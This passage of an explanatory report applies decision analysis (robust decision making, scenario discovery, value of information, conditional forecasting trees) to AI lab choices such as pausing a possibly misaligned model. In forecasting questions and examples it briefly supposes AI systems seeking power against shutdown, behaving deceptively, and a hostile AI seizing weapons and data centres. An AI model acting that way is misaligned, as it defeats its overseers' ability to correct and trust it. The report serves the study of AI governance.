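Outside the box, only 40 of 750 futures fail, or about 5%, so these two conditions explain most of the failures. Further peeling would raise density but lower coverage. For example, a box of 120 futures with 100 failures would have a density of 83% but a coverage of only 50%. PRIM produces a series of boxes, and the analyst has to pick one. Lempert adds that the result must be simple enough to understand. A box with seven conditions might have higher density and coverage, but few people could plan around it.

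The analyst chooses how thick the slices are. Thin slices are usually better, according to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), but they can lead PRIM to trim the ends of ranges that should have stayed whole. An analyst who takes such a box literally may worry about a condition that makes no real difference. CART instead divides all the futures into separate regions. It often does better on coverage and density, but researchers have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

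A density of 64% means that the plan failed in 64% of the simulated futures that met those conditions. This is not the plan's probability of failing under those conditions, because the computer drew the futures evenly from ranges that the analyst chose, without assuming that they were equally likely. If the analyst had let the fix take up to 36 months, the plan would have failed in more of the 1,000 futures, though nothing about the lab or its rival would have changed.

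### From a box to a decision

The lab's decisions can affect both conditions that define the box in the example, though neither condition is itself a decision. How long the fix takes depends partly on how hard alignment is, which nobody can choose, and partly on how much alignment research the lab's executives have already chosen to fund. How far behind the rival is depends partly on whether it can steal the lab's models, as China does in *AI 2027*, so the security budget matters too. If more research cut the fix from twelve months to eight, the lab would move from the part of the simulation where 64% of futures fail to the part where about 5% do. The research budget, set perhaps a year before anyone sees a warning sign, is therefore a candidate decision point.

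Sensitivity analysis is a simpler way to find variables that matter. The analyst changes an input and sees how much the result changes. A sensitive variable is a decision point only if some actor can control or influence it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates the chance that a country makes a dash for nuclear weapons, called a breakout, as AI helps both with building them and with detecting the attempt. Over ten years, the chance is 16% if AI's effect is limited and 33% if it is transformative. An arms-control agency can't do much about which of these happens. But the risk is also sensitive to the minimum chance of detection, which governments can raise by testing more environmental samples around the world for traces of nuclear work. It is sensitive, too, to how readily countries seize an opportunity to break out, which governments can reduce by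 giving worried countries security assurances. The study finds that these two changes reduce the risk most.

Simulations like these help estimate one part of leverage, the difference in value between the options. They do not show whether the executives would approve the research budget or whether a government would keep its assurances.

### A transport plan for Sacramento

The Sacramento Area Council of Governments, a regional planning body in California, adopted a transport plan in 2016. The plan was meant to improve mobility and fairness by 2035 while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gas emissions, mainly through selected transport investments and more compact housing. Lempert and several colleagues used RDM to test the plan in many simulated futures, using a simple model fitted to the council's travel model.

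They marked each future by whether the plan met all its goals, which meant that people could make many trips while total emissions stayed low. Scenario discovery then showed that success depended mostly on three variables: how fuel-efficient cars become, how strongly people's driving responds to its cost, and how strongly it responds to economic growth. The council could use these results to see where its plan was vulnerable and how it might respond.

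A regional council does not set any of the three variables. It can build bus lanes and encourage denser housing, but carmakers and higher levels of government largely determine fuel efficiency. The plan therefore depended partly on other people's decisions. Knowing this, the council can prepare extra measures in case cars improve slowly. But an analyst who stopped at the list of important variables would not have identified any decision for the council to make.

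Lempert also uses regret to look for compromises between people with different values. In an invented example, a town on a clean lake must decide how much development to allow without knowing how much pollution the lake can take. He considers three groups that put different weights on order, equality and individual freedom, finds good policies for each, and measures how much each group would regret the others' policies. He then searches for policies that all three can tolerate. One candidate is to hold regulation constant until development becomes clean enough, then relax it. Labs and their critics disagree about values as well as facts, so this procedure could be useful for AI.

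### Proposals for AI

No published study appears to have applied every step of RDM to the decisions of AI labs or their regulators, though several people have recommended doing so or something similar. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM for choosing what governments should have ready for AI crises. Planners would write a broad set of scenarios and list the capabilities each would require, as the US emergency agency FEMA already does for other disasters. The list would be far longer than any government could afford, so planners would favour capabilities that are useful in many futures, along with cheap protection against the worst ones. This is a more systematic version of what RAND's players did when they looked for "no-regret" responses.

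RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to structure a range of scenarios, rather than looking for the best policy for a single estimate.

Other proposals use agent-based models, which simulate many people or organisations that each follow their own rules. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes a policy laboratory in which simulated companies and other actors respond to new regulations. Researchers would look for rules that strengthen or undermine each other, and for rules that increase the harm they are meant to reduce. A company might comply only on paper, for example, or move to a country with weaker laws. In *decision engine for modelling ai in society*, Jonas, Echo and colleagues announced a similar sandbox for testing AI policies. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes simulation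 as one of the most underused tools in AI governance and argues that its value lies in revealing how people might adapt to a rule, not in predicting what will happen.

### The case for adaptive rules

People usually want such models because AI development is a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small change can have a large effect. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out that new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and that failures can spread because a flaw in one widely used model turns up in every product built on it. They conclude that regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, and that rules should change as evidence comes in.

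They argue for acting early by analogy with pandemics, an acute case of the Collingridge dilemma. Officials know least about a disease when closing a border would do the most good, so the case for a strong measure can weaken as the evidence improves. This usefully corrects the idea that regulators should always start gently and tighten the rules later. The analogy is limited, though, because officials in a pandemic can learn from earlier epidemics and count the cases.

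Kolt and colleagues also found that the main AI governance frameworks of the US, China and the EU can all be revised but do not specify what information should lead to a revision. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. Scenario discovery could still help fill the gap. If it shows that a rule fails mainly when two conditions hold together, regulators know which conditions to watch.

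*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes adaptive rules for public bodies that should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up. The rules include stricter controls that take effect when certain capabilities or incidents appear. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework. An RDM study could test it by comparing it with a fixed set of rules in the same simulated futures. Adaptive rules would probably do better where progress is uneven, but they could do worse where the government is slow to notice a change.

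### Simulations that come close

The closest published work to scenario discovery in an AI model concerns science funding. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) simulates a funding system that uses AI to help review proposals, while scientists resist, go to court or submit more proposals. The study ran 5,000 simulated futures, varying 37 inputs at once and sampling evenly across each input's range. It sorted the outcomes by whether the system kept its capacity, its legitimacy, both or neither. In one outcome, the "zombie state", the system can still do its work but has lost its legitimacy.

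The researchers trained a second program to predict the outcome from the inputs. They then measured how much each input matters by scrambling its values and checking how much worse the predictions got. This sensitivity analysis is thorough, but it only ranks the inputs. PRIM would identify the input values at which bad outcomes start, and an RDM study would also run several competing policies through the same 5,000 futures and revise the ones that failed.

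A few economic models directly address races between AI developers, but they test a much narrower range of assumptions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) repeats its analysis with ten versions of how safety research works. In some, safety research also speeds up capabilities, and in some, the danger continues after the period of rapid progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a case in which a leader and a follower both keep to a 36-month pause. The chance of a global catastrophe is still 10.3%, and 8.9 percentage points of that come from the follower, whose safety research is slower. If the follower's safety research matches the leader's, the chance falls to 1.5%. This suggests that the leader's decision whether to share its safety research could be a high-leverage one, though the model's numbers are only illustrative.

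*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) searched a huge number of policy combinations but tested them on only three short stories about the future. Members of the public had suggested 31 actions against AI-driven political manipulation, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI, which can be combined in just over 2 billion ways. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates, searched for sets of actions that scored well on harm reduction, cost and public support. To estimate the reduction in harm, a language model rewrote the stories as if the policies were in force, and another model, trained to imitate the public's ratings, judged how severe the remaining harm was.

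The results depended heavily on the weights. The algorithm chose a few cheap and popular actions when the three goals counted equally, but a long and varied list when reducing harm came first. Varying the weights is a good way to explore disagreement about values. But three stories can't show whether a policy is robust, and Barnett and colleagues stress that they measured perceived harm, not actual harm.

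Language models can also play the actors in a simulation. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) introduces PolicyCast, a system that forecasts what will happen to proposed AI policies, built on records of 1,260 earlier ones. Across three families of language models, simulating the actors separately gave worse forecasts than giving one model some concrete precedents and asking it to consider all the actors at once. Adding more lifelike actors to an agent-based model of AI governance may therefore not make it more accurate.

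*Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (2023), a Delft University of Technology master's thesis published by the Dutch research organisation TNO, studies how competition over autonomous military capabilities could lead to arms races.

### Does the model only return its assumptions?

One objection to simulations is that they only give back what their builders put in, and the builders of the economic models largely accept this. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) takes its risk judgements from the AI Futures Project and warns that the resulting numbers "are not estimates". *Agreements Have a Clock* and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) use the same group's judgement that the risk would be 40% if developers had to make a documented case for safety. All three models apply that figure to a pause, which is a further assumption. Agreement among them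 therefore does not amount to three independent findings.

Lempert distinguishes two ways to use models. A predictive model collects everything known about a system and stands in for it, so it has to be accurate. People use an exploratory model to see what follows from different assumptions, without favouring any of them. For example, the claim that a pause usually fails when the fix is slow and the rival is close can be useful even if nobody knows how slow the fix will be.

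Running many simulations deals well with uncertain numbers, but less well with things missing from the model. If the model contains no way for a rival to steal the lab's work, more runs will not reveal that danger. Analysts can reduce the problem by using models with different structures, as the climate study does. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and involving decision-makers and the public in the analysis. Tabletop exercises should also help, since players often bring up things the organisers forgot.

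### Do extreme futures count for too much?

Another objection is that one far-fetched future can decide the result. This matters most for the max-min rule, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, finds this rule often too conservative. Suppose the lab in the pause example could also shelve its model for good, which would score 61 whether or not the model was aligned. Max-min would favour shelving over pausing because its worst score is 61 rather than 60, even though shelving scores 19 points lower than pausing if the model is aligned and only one point higher if it is not. Min-max regret avoids this mistake because the worst regret is 39 for shelving and still 20 for pausing.

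But min-max regret has a similar weakness. Suppose somebody adds a future in which a reckless rival takes over during the pause, so that pausing scores 0 and continuing scores 90. Pausing now has a worst regret of 90, and the rule selects continuing, however unlikely that future is. An analyst who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing which futures to include.

RDM does not require either rule. An analyst can count the futures in which a policy does acceptably well, and one strange future in a thousand will hardly change the count. The analyst can also bring probabilities back in after scenario discovery has found the conditions that matter. In the original pause example, colleagues only have to agree on which side of 0.25 the probability of misalignment lies. If one says 0.3 and another says 0.5, they can agree to pause. If one says 0.2 and the other 0.3, they still disagree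 about what to do, and more tests may be worth running before the lab decides.

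## Working out what information is worth before a decision

A lab whose staff disagree about whether to pause can run more tests before it decides. Tests take time and money, so the lab needs a rough estimate of how much the results would improve its choice. Decision analysts call this the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing instead of after. They can work it out before anyone runs the test, using the same scores and probabilities they use for the decision itself.

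Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, gave the formulas for business problems such as whether to sample a batch of parts before accepting it. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, explained that Claude Shannon's measure of information was not enough for decision-makers because it depends only on probabilities. By Shannon's measure, news that a man lost all his money in the stock market contains as much information as news that he ate whale steak for supper, if the two events were equally likely. Howard wanted a measure that also accounted for consequences.

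### What a clairvoyant would be worth

Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal something uncertain for a fee. In the pause example, the clairvoyant would tell the lab whether its model is misaligned. The probability that it is misaligned is 0.3. Continuing scores 100 if the model is aligned and 0 if it is misaligned. Pausing scores 80 if the model is aligned and 60 if it is misaligned. Without the clairvoyant, the lab's best choice is to pause, which has an expected value of 74.

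With the clairvoyant's help, the lab would continue if the model was aligned, scoring 100, and pause if it was misaligned, scoring 60. It does not yet know which answer it will hear, so the expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. Perfect information is therefore worth 88 − 74 = 14 points. In general:

**value of perfect information = E[max u(a, s)] − max E[u(a, s)]**

Here u(a, s) is the score of option a when the truth is s, max takes the highest score among the options, and E averages over the possible truths, weighted by their probabilities. With perfect information, the lab picks the best option for each truth and then averages, whereas without it the lab has to average first and pick one option for every truth.

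Calculating regret gives the same answer, since pausing has an expected regret of 0.7 × 20 = 14. Raiffa and Schlaifer, who called regret "opportunity loss", showed that perfect information is always worth the expected regret of the best choice made without it.

No real test can be worth more than a clairvoyant's perfect information. Howard compared clairvoyance to the Carnot engine, the ideal that engineers use to judge real engines. If the delay from an investigation would lose the lab 15 points, and perfect information is worth less than that, the lab can reject the investigation without asking how accurate it is.

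In this case, all 14 points come from good news, which would let the lab avoid an unnecessary pause. Bad news wouldn't change the decision, because the lab would pause anyway. For a colleague who puts the probability of misalignment at 0.2 and would otherwise continue, the test is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12 points, all from bad news. People who disagree about pausing can therefore have good reasons to want the same test.

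### What a real test would be worth

Suppose a test flags 80% of misaligned models, but also wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. There are four possible outcomes:

| Model | Test result | Probability | Lab's choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Clear | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | Continue | 100 |
| Aligned | Flagged | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | Pause | 80 |
| Misaligned | Flagged | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Pause | 60 |
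| Misaligned | Clear | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Continue | 0 |

The lab cannot see the first column, so it has to base its choice on the test result. A flag has a probability of 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31, and it raises the probability of misalignment to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77. A clear result lowers it to 0.06 / 0.69, or about 0.09. Pausing is better whenever the probability of misalignment is above 0.25, so the lab should pause after a flag and continue after a clear result.

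The expected value is 0.63 × 100 + 0.07 × 80 + 0.24 × 60 + 0.06 × 0 = 83, so the test is worth 83 − 74 = 9 points. If it costs 2 points to run, the net gain is 7. The general formula, with z for the test result, is:

**value of a test = E[max E[u(a, s) | z]] − max E[u(a, s)]**

The inner average is over the possible truths, weighted by the probabilities the lab would hold after seeing result z. The lab picks the best option for each result and then averages over the results.

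### Information that changes nothing

A test that flags only 30% of misaligned models, with the same false alarm rate, is worth nothing to this lab. A flag raises the probability of misalignment to 0.56, and the lab pauses, as it would have done without the test. A clear result lowers the probability to 0.21 / 0.84 = 0.25, where continuing is no better than pausing. If the test caught fewer misaligned models, the probability after a clear result would stay above 0.25, and the lab should pause whatever the result.

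The weak test moves the lab's probability from 0.3 to either 0.56 or 0.25, but it has no value for this decision because neither result leads to a better choice. Similarly, forecasters building conditional trees look for questions whose answers would greatly shift a forecast, but such a question can be worthless to somebody who would do the same thing whatever the answer. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, knowing who had launched the attack was worth nothing for the "no-regret" responses, which made sense whoever was responsible.

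Before dismissing a test, though, an analyst should check which other choices it could affect. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on experiments with AI products, argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in a decision, but not necessarily the decision whether to launch. A test of a coding agent's debugging may show developers what to fix even if the weakness it finds is too minor to delay a release. The weak alignment test might similarly help the lab decide which models to study more closely.

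### Why leverage does not add up

A test helps only if the lab can act on it. Suppose the lab will always continue by default, for an expected value of 70. The better test, which catches 80% of misaligned models, and the ability to pause then produce these gains:

| | Lab cannot pause | Lab can pause |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 4 |
| Better test | 0 | 13 |

A lab that cannot pause will continue whatever the test finds, so it gains nothing from the test alone. A lab that can pause but has no test gains 4 by pausing every time. A lab with both pauses mainly when it needs to and gains 13.

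The test and the ability to pause are each worth more if the lab already has the other. The test adds 9 points if the lab can pause and nothing if it can't. The ability to pause adds 13 points with the test and 4 without it. Adding the 9 and the 13 would give 22 points, but the lab can gain only 13 in all.

Pausing after a flag is worth about 42 points more than continuing, but that choice has no leverage if the executives would pause by default once they saw a probability of 0.77. In that case, the leverage is in the earlier decisions to fund the test and to prepare for a pause, for example by getting the board's agreement in advance. If such preparation raised the chance of carrying out a pause from 0.5 to 0.9, it would gain 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points without the test and 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 points with it.

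*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that may have had more information than it could use. Its evaluation programme produced findings every fortnight, but the company changed the production system only three times. After one release in April, critical failures rose for six weeks before they fell, which the study interprets as a delay between finding a problem and repairing it. The study concludes that repairs were probably scarcer than information, though it notes that a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns of a similar problem with tests for dangerous capabilities, since other priorities may override accurate results.

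Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In Howard's main example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. Its costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its costs would add only 1/96. Knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, because the company could bid just below it whenever the contract looked profitable. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum, because the company would then never win a contract that lost money.

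Two sources of information can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. The clairvoyant is worth 14 points to the lab and the better test is worth 9, but the two together are worth only 14, because the test adds nothing once the lab knows the truth.

### Keeping a choice open

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives. If the lab expects to learn something soon, it therefore has a reason to avoid choices it cannot undo.

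Suppose the lab could also publish the model's weights, which would score 110 if the model was aligned and 0 if it was misaligned. The expected value is 0.7 × 110 = 77, so publishing beats both pausing (74) and continuing (70). If the result of the better test is due in a month, though, the lab could keep the weights private until then, publish them if the test found no misalignment, and pause if it did. The expected value of this plan is 0.63 × 110 + 0.07 × 80 + 0.24 × 60 = 89.3. The option to wait is therefore worth 12.3 points, and the lab should publish now only if a month's delay would reduce the expected value by more than that.

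Publishing at once would have looked like the best choice in a decision tree that left out the test. The test is easy to leave out because its result is not part of today's choice. Option value, like the value of the test, depends on being able to act on the result. If investors would insist on publication whatever the result, waiting would gain nothing.

Waiting can close off options. A lab that pauses for a year may lose its lead for good, and with it any influence over how its rivals behave. For each option, the analyst has to ask what the lab could still do afterwards.

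One way to use option value is to ask an earlier question. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example in which a robot company has to decide whether to deploy a product. The paper instead asks whether the company should keep investing in safety controls and in the evidence needed to justify deployment. It notes that halting this work is reversible. The company can wait to decide on deployment until it has the evidence.

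### When more information makes things worse

A lab that can ignore a test result should never expect to be worse off for seeing it, apart from the time and money the test takes. In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that a more informative experiment never increases the expected loss of someone who makes the best use of the results. This holds on average, but a single result can still mislead, as when a misaligned model passes the test and the lab continues.

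The guarantee fails if whoever acts on the result follows a poor rule. Suppose a test catches only 20% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones, and company policy requires any model that passes to go ahead. Following the test result gives an expected value of 0.63 × 100 + 0.07 × 80 + 0.06 × 60 = 72.2. Pausing without a test would have given 74, so using the test lowers the expected value by 1.8 points. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as what somebody could gain by using it optimally, and treats what people actually do with it as a separate question.

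In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (October 2026), Iqbal and Rainforth worked out when this problem arises. They studied experimenters who collect data for someone else to act on, as when a drug company runs a trial and a regulator applies a fixed statistical test to the results. The experimenter's expected loss has two parts. One is the loss that would remain if the experimenter made the best use of the data. The other, which they call the incompatibility cost, is the extra loss from using the other party's decision rule instead. More informative data cannot increase the first part, but it can increase the second by more than it reduces the first.

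Suppose a regulator orders a pause only if it thinks a model is more likely than not to be misaligned. It initially puts the probability at 0.6, so it orders a pause, which has an expected value of 80 − 20 × 0.6 = 68. A new test will move the probability to 0.4 or 0.8, with equal chances. At 0.8 the regulator still orders a pause, worth 64. At 0.4 it lets the lab continue, worth 60, although a pause would be worth 72. The average is 62, so the test lowers the expected value by 6 points, even though it is accurate and the regulator understands it correctly.

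Iqbal and Rainforth proved that more information is certain not to hurt, whatever the experiment, only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of the probability, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. If loss is the shortfall from 100, the regulator's expected loss is 40 at a probability of 0.4, 32 at 0.6 and 36 at 0.8. The line between the first and last points is at 38 when the probability is 0.6, which is above 32, so the regulator's rule fails the condition. A rule that always picks the best option meets it. The proof applies only when there are finitely many possible truths and the rule depends on the data solely through the resulting probabilities.

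They also simulated a manufacturer that inspects a batch of goods, which destroys some of them, to persuade a customer to accept the batch. The customer suspects four of the batch's 16 zones and accepts only if at least 80% sure that the batch is good. When the manufacturer inspected until its own decision was settled, the customer accepted fewer than 1% of batches, and the manufacturer did worse than if it had inspected at random. When it took the customer's rule into account, it sent 96% of its first five inspections to the suspect zones, inspected longer, and lost about half as much as it did with random inspection.

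A safety team that is convinced a model is misaligned could make the first manufacturer's mistake by ending its tests while the board still needs more evidence, or evidence about something else. The team should find out early what would persuade the board to pause.

This advice could also help a lab that wants to persuade a regulator that a dangerous model is safe. Iqbal and Rainforth show that a decision-maker who sees all the data and uses it well can expect to do no worse than with no data, no matter who chose the experiments. This guarantee no longer holds if the experimenter withholds some results and the decision-maker takes the rest at face value. This is a good reason to require labs to hand over every test result.

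Good information can also discourage people from looking for more. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who receive advice from an AI system and then decide how much checking to do themselves. In the model, more informative advice can make their final decisions worse, because they may skip valuable checks when the advice is not yet accurate enough to replace those checks.

Rivals can also cause losses, even if the lab uses its information perfectly, because the lab can't stop them from reacting to a test result. Howard assumed that the rival bid would stay the same whatever his company did. In a race between labs, a rival that learned of a flagged test might speed up to take advantage of the leader's trouble. If this took 30 points off the value of every pause that followed a flag, the better test would lose the lab 0.31 × 30 = 9.3 points, slightly more than the 9 it gains.

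### When people dispute the probabilities

All these calculations start from a probability of misalignment, which the lab's staff disagree about. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought such disagreement mattered more before a test than after it. Once the data are in, people with quite different starting views may reach practically the same conclusion. But when each round of data collection is costly, whether to collect any depends critically on the starting view. Raiffa and Schlaifer considered it the decision-maker's unavoidable responsibility to state one, however thin the evidence.

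The pause example partly supports them. Below, the better test catches 80% of misaligned models and the weaker one catches 30%. Both wrongly flag 10% of aligned models.

| Probability of misalignment | Choice without a test | Worth of perfect information | Worth of better test | Worth of weaker test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Continue | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Continue | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.3 | Pause | 14 | 9 | 0 |
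| 0.5 | Pause | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The better test is worth 18 times as much at a starting view of 0.3 as at 0.05, so the starting view matters. But if running the test means giving up 2 points, colleagues at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 should all still want to run it, even though they disagree about whether to pause, and only the one at 0.05 should object. People who cannot agree on a decision can therefore sometimes agree on what to find out first, which is useful under deep uncertainty.

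The weaker test is worth 2 points to the colleague at 0.2 and nothing to the others. At 0.2, a flag changes the choice from continuing to pausing. The colleague at 0.05 should continue even after a flag, and those at 0.3 and 0.5 should pause even after a clear result.

The staff may also disagree about how accurate the test is. Nobody can directly measure what share of misaligned models it catches without models known to be misaligned. An analyst can repeat the calculation for a range of detection rates, as in robust decision making, and find the rate below which the test isn't worth running. With a starting probability of 0.3 and 10% false alarms, the better test is worth 2 points or more if it catches at least 41% of misaligned models. The staff then only have to agree on whether the true rate is at least 41%.

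Staff may disagree about what the test found. *The Value of Knowledge* points out that the standard theory seems to assume that evidence makes something certain, such as that the model was flagged. It also describes a more general rule, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for evidence that makes something only probable. If the lab is 90% sure that the result should count as a flag, it takes a weighted average of the probabilities it would have reached with and without a flag: 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.70. This is still well above 0.25, so the doubt does not affect the decision.

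The calculated value of information, like regret, depends on which options the analyst has thought of. If the analyst has not listed a repair that would make a pause unnecessary, the chance of finding one adds nothing to the calculated value of an investigation. The calculation therefore tends to undervalue open-ended research compared with a test whose possible results the analyst can list in advance.

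## Asking forecasters which events would change their estimates

The lab in the pause example had to list its options and score every outcome to put a value on a test. Many people who think about AI risk face no such decision and have only a rough forecast of how things will turn out, but they can still ask which events would change that forecast most. A conditional tree is a set of linked forecasting questions that people choose because the answers would shift their estimate of a distant outcome.

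The Forecasting Research Institute ran the main experiment with this method between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The distant outcome was human extinction due to AI by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

### From interviews to questions

The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term forecasts. Each interview took about an hour. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then thought of events that were at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They picked the best event and gave the probability of extinction they would hold if it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and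 2070.

Question writers turned the interview answers into 75 forecasting questions, most with detailed rules for resolving them. One interviewee worried that AI would keep people from controlling their own lives in some administrative domain. The resulting question lists five ways this could happen, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

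Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick forecasts to help choose a shortlist, and the same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts also each answered a few of the shortlisted questions.

### How the score works

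A question scores well if its answer can be expected to move the forecast a long way. Let p be the forecaster's present probability of extinction and q the probability after hearing the answer. The researchers measured the size of the move by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

**D(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))**

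This is zero if the forecast stays where it was and grows as q moves away from p. If c is the probability that the event happens, the question's score is the average move:

**score = c × D(q if yes, p) + (1 − c) × D(q if no, p)**

A question whose answer would settle whether extinction will happen gets the maximum score, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's initial probability of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues gave each score as a percentage of this maximum, because the maximum is low for someone who starts close to 0%.

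Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happened, the forecast would rise to 30%. If it did not, the forecast would have to fall to 5%, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The two changes measure 0.154 and 0.017, so the question's score is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017 = 0.044, about 14% of this forecaster's maximum of 0.325.

Many of the forecasters struggled at first to give consistent probabilities. The forecaster in this example could not put extinction at 60% if the event happened, because multiplying that by the event's 20% probability gives 12%, which is more than the forecaster's 10% overall probability of extinction.

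### The highest-scoring questions

These are the average scores for some of the questions that did best with at least one group:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, unintended by any human, and the world's response hardly reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems lock many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, or housing and jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
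| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

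For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The best of these, whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times higher on average (p = .025). For questions with later dates, the difference was elevenfold but not statistically significant.

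The comparison favors the interview questions. The researchers had shortlisted most of them because they did well in the quick round, which included some of the same superforecasters, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. The best of several hundred platform questions might have done better. The researchers also shortlisted one 2030 question about AI systems buying goods by themselves, chosen at random from the bottom half of the interview set. It scored 0.02%, below seven of the ten popular questions, so filtering may matter as much as interviewing experts.

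With eight forecasters, one person can also change the ranking. One superforecaster gave the lockout event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's probability of extinction therefore came from scenarios in which the event happens, which gives a score of 25%. The other seven forecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%. Without this one answer, the average score for the 2030 interview questions would fall from 1.2% to about 0.8%, still well above the 0.1% or so for the platform questions. But no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant, so the order of the table means little.

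Seven of the superforecasters later considered all sixteen combinations of answers to four top questions: the million deaths, the lockout, the shutdown and the pathogens. Their average forecast of extinction, by then 0.94%, would rise about elevenfold if all four events happened and fall to about a third if none did.

None of the questions in the table is due before 2030, so it is too early to say whether the forecasters would change their minds as they expected. Only one of the 75 questions is due in 2026, and it did not make the shortlist. It requires two of three conditions to be met, one of which is that three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use.

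The wording of some questions may also allow a yes before anything alarming has happened. One shortlisted question came from an expert who imagined a deployed AI system doing something bad or deceptive, and an investigation finding that this was not a mistake. As written, the answer is also yes if a top lab publicly reports that one of its best models behaved deceptively. Labs now publish such findings from their own safety tests, so the answer may already be yes without the kind of incident the expert imagined.

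The method takes a lot of work, though language models could probably do some of it. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a small tournament in 2023 in which people judged questions without knowing whether a human or a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 had written them. The model's questions were rated more informative on average, and current models are far more capable.

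### Moving a forecast without improving a decision

McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures how far an answer would move a forecast of extinction, not how much it would improve anyone's choice. An answer can move a forecast without improving any choice. In the pause example, the weaker test, which catches 30% of misaligned models, is worth nothing to a lab that starts at 0.3. Yet applying the formula to the probability of misalignment gives the test a score of 4.7%, higher than all but one of the superforecasters' questions. For the colleague who starts at 0.2, the test scores slightly lower, at 4.5%, but is worth 2 points.

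An event can even be highly informative but leave people unable to act on it. News that a hostile superintelligent AI had taken control of the world's weapons and data centres would raise most forecasts of extinction close to 100%, but nobody could use it. The superforecasters' top question partly has this problem, since the answer is yes only after a million people have died and the world has failed to respond properly. The experts' top question cannot be settled as a yes until 2070, which is too late to help a lab decide whether to pause now.

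The interviews may have encouraged this. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more likely ones, much as scenario writers do. To find a decision point behind such an event, an analyst has to ask who could have prevented it. For the lockout, that might be a legislature deciding whether banks may let an AI system freeze an account without human approval.

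### Eight weeks of argument

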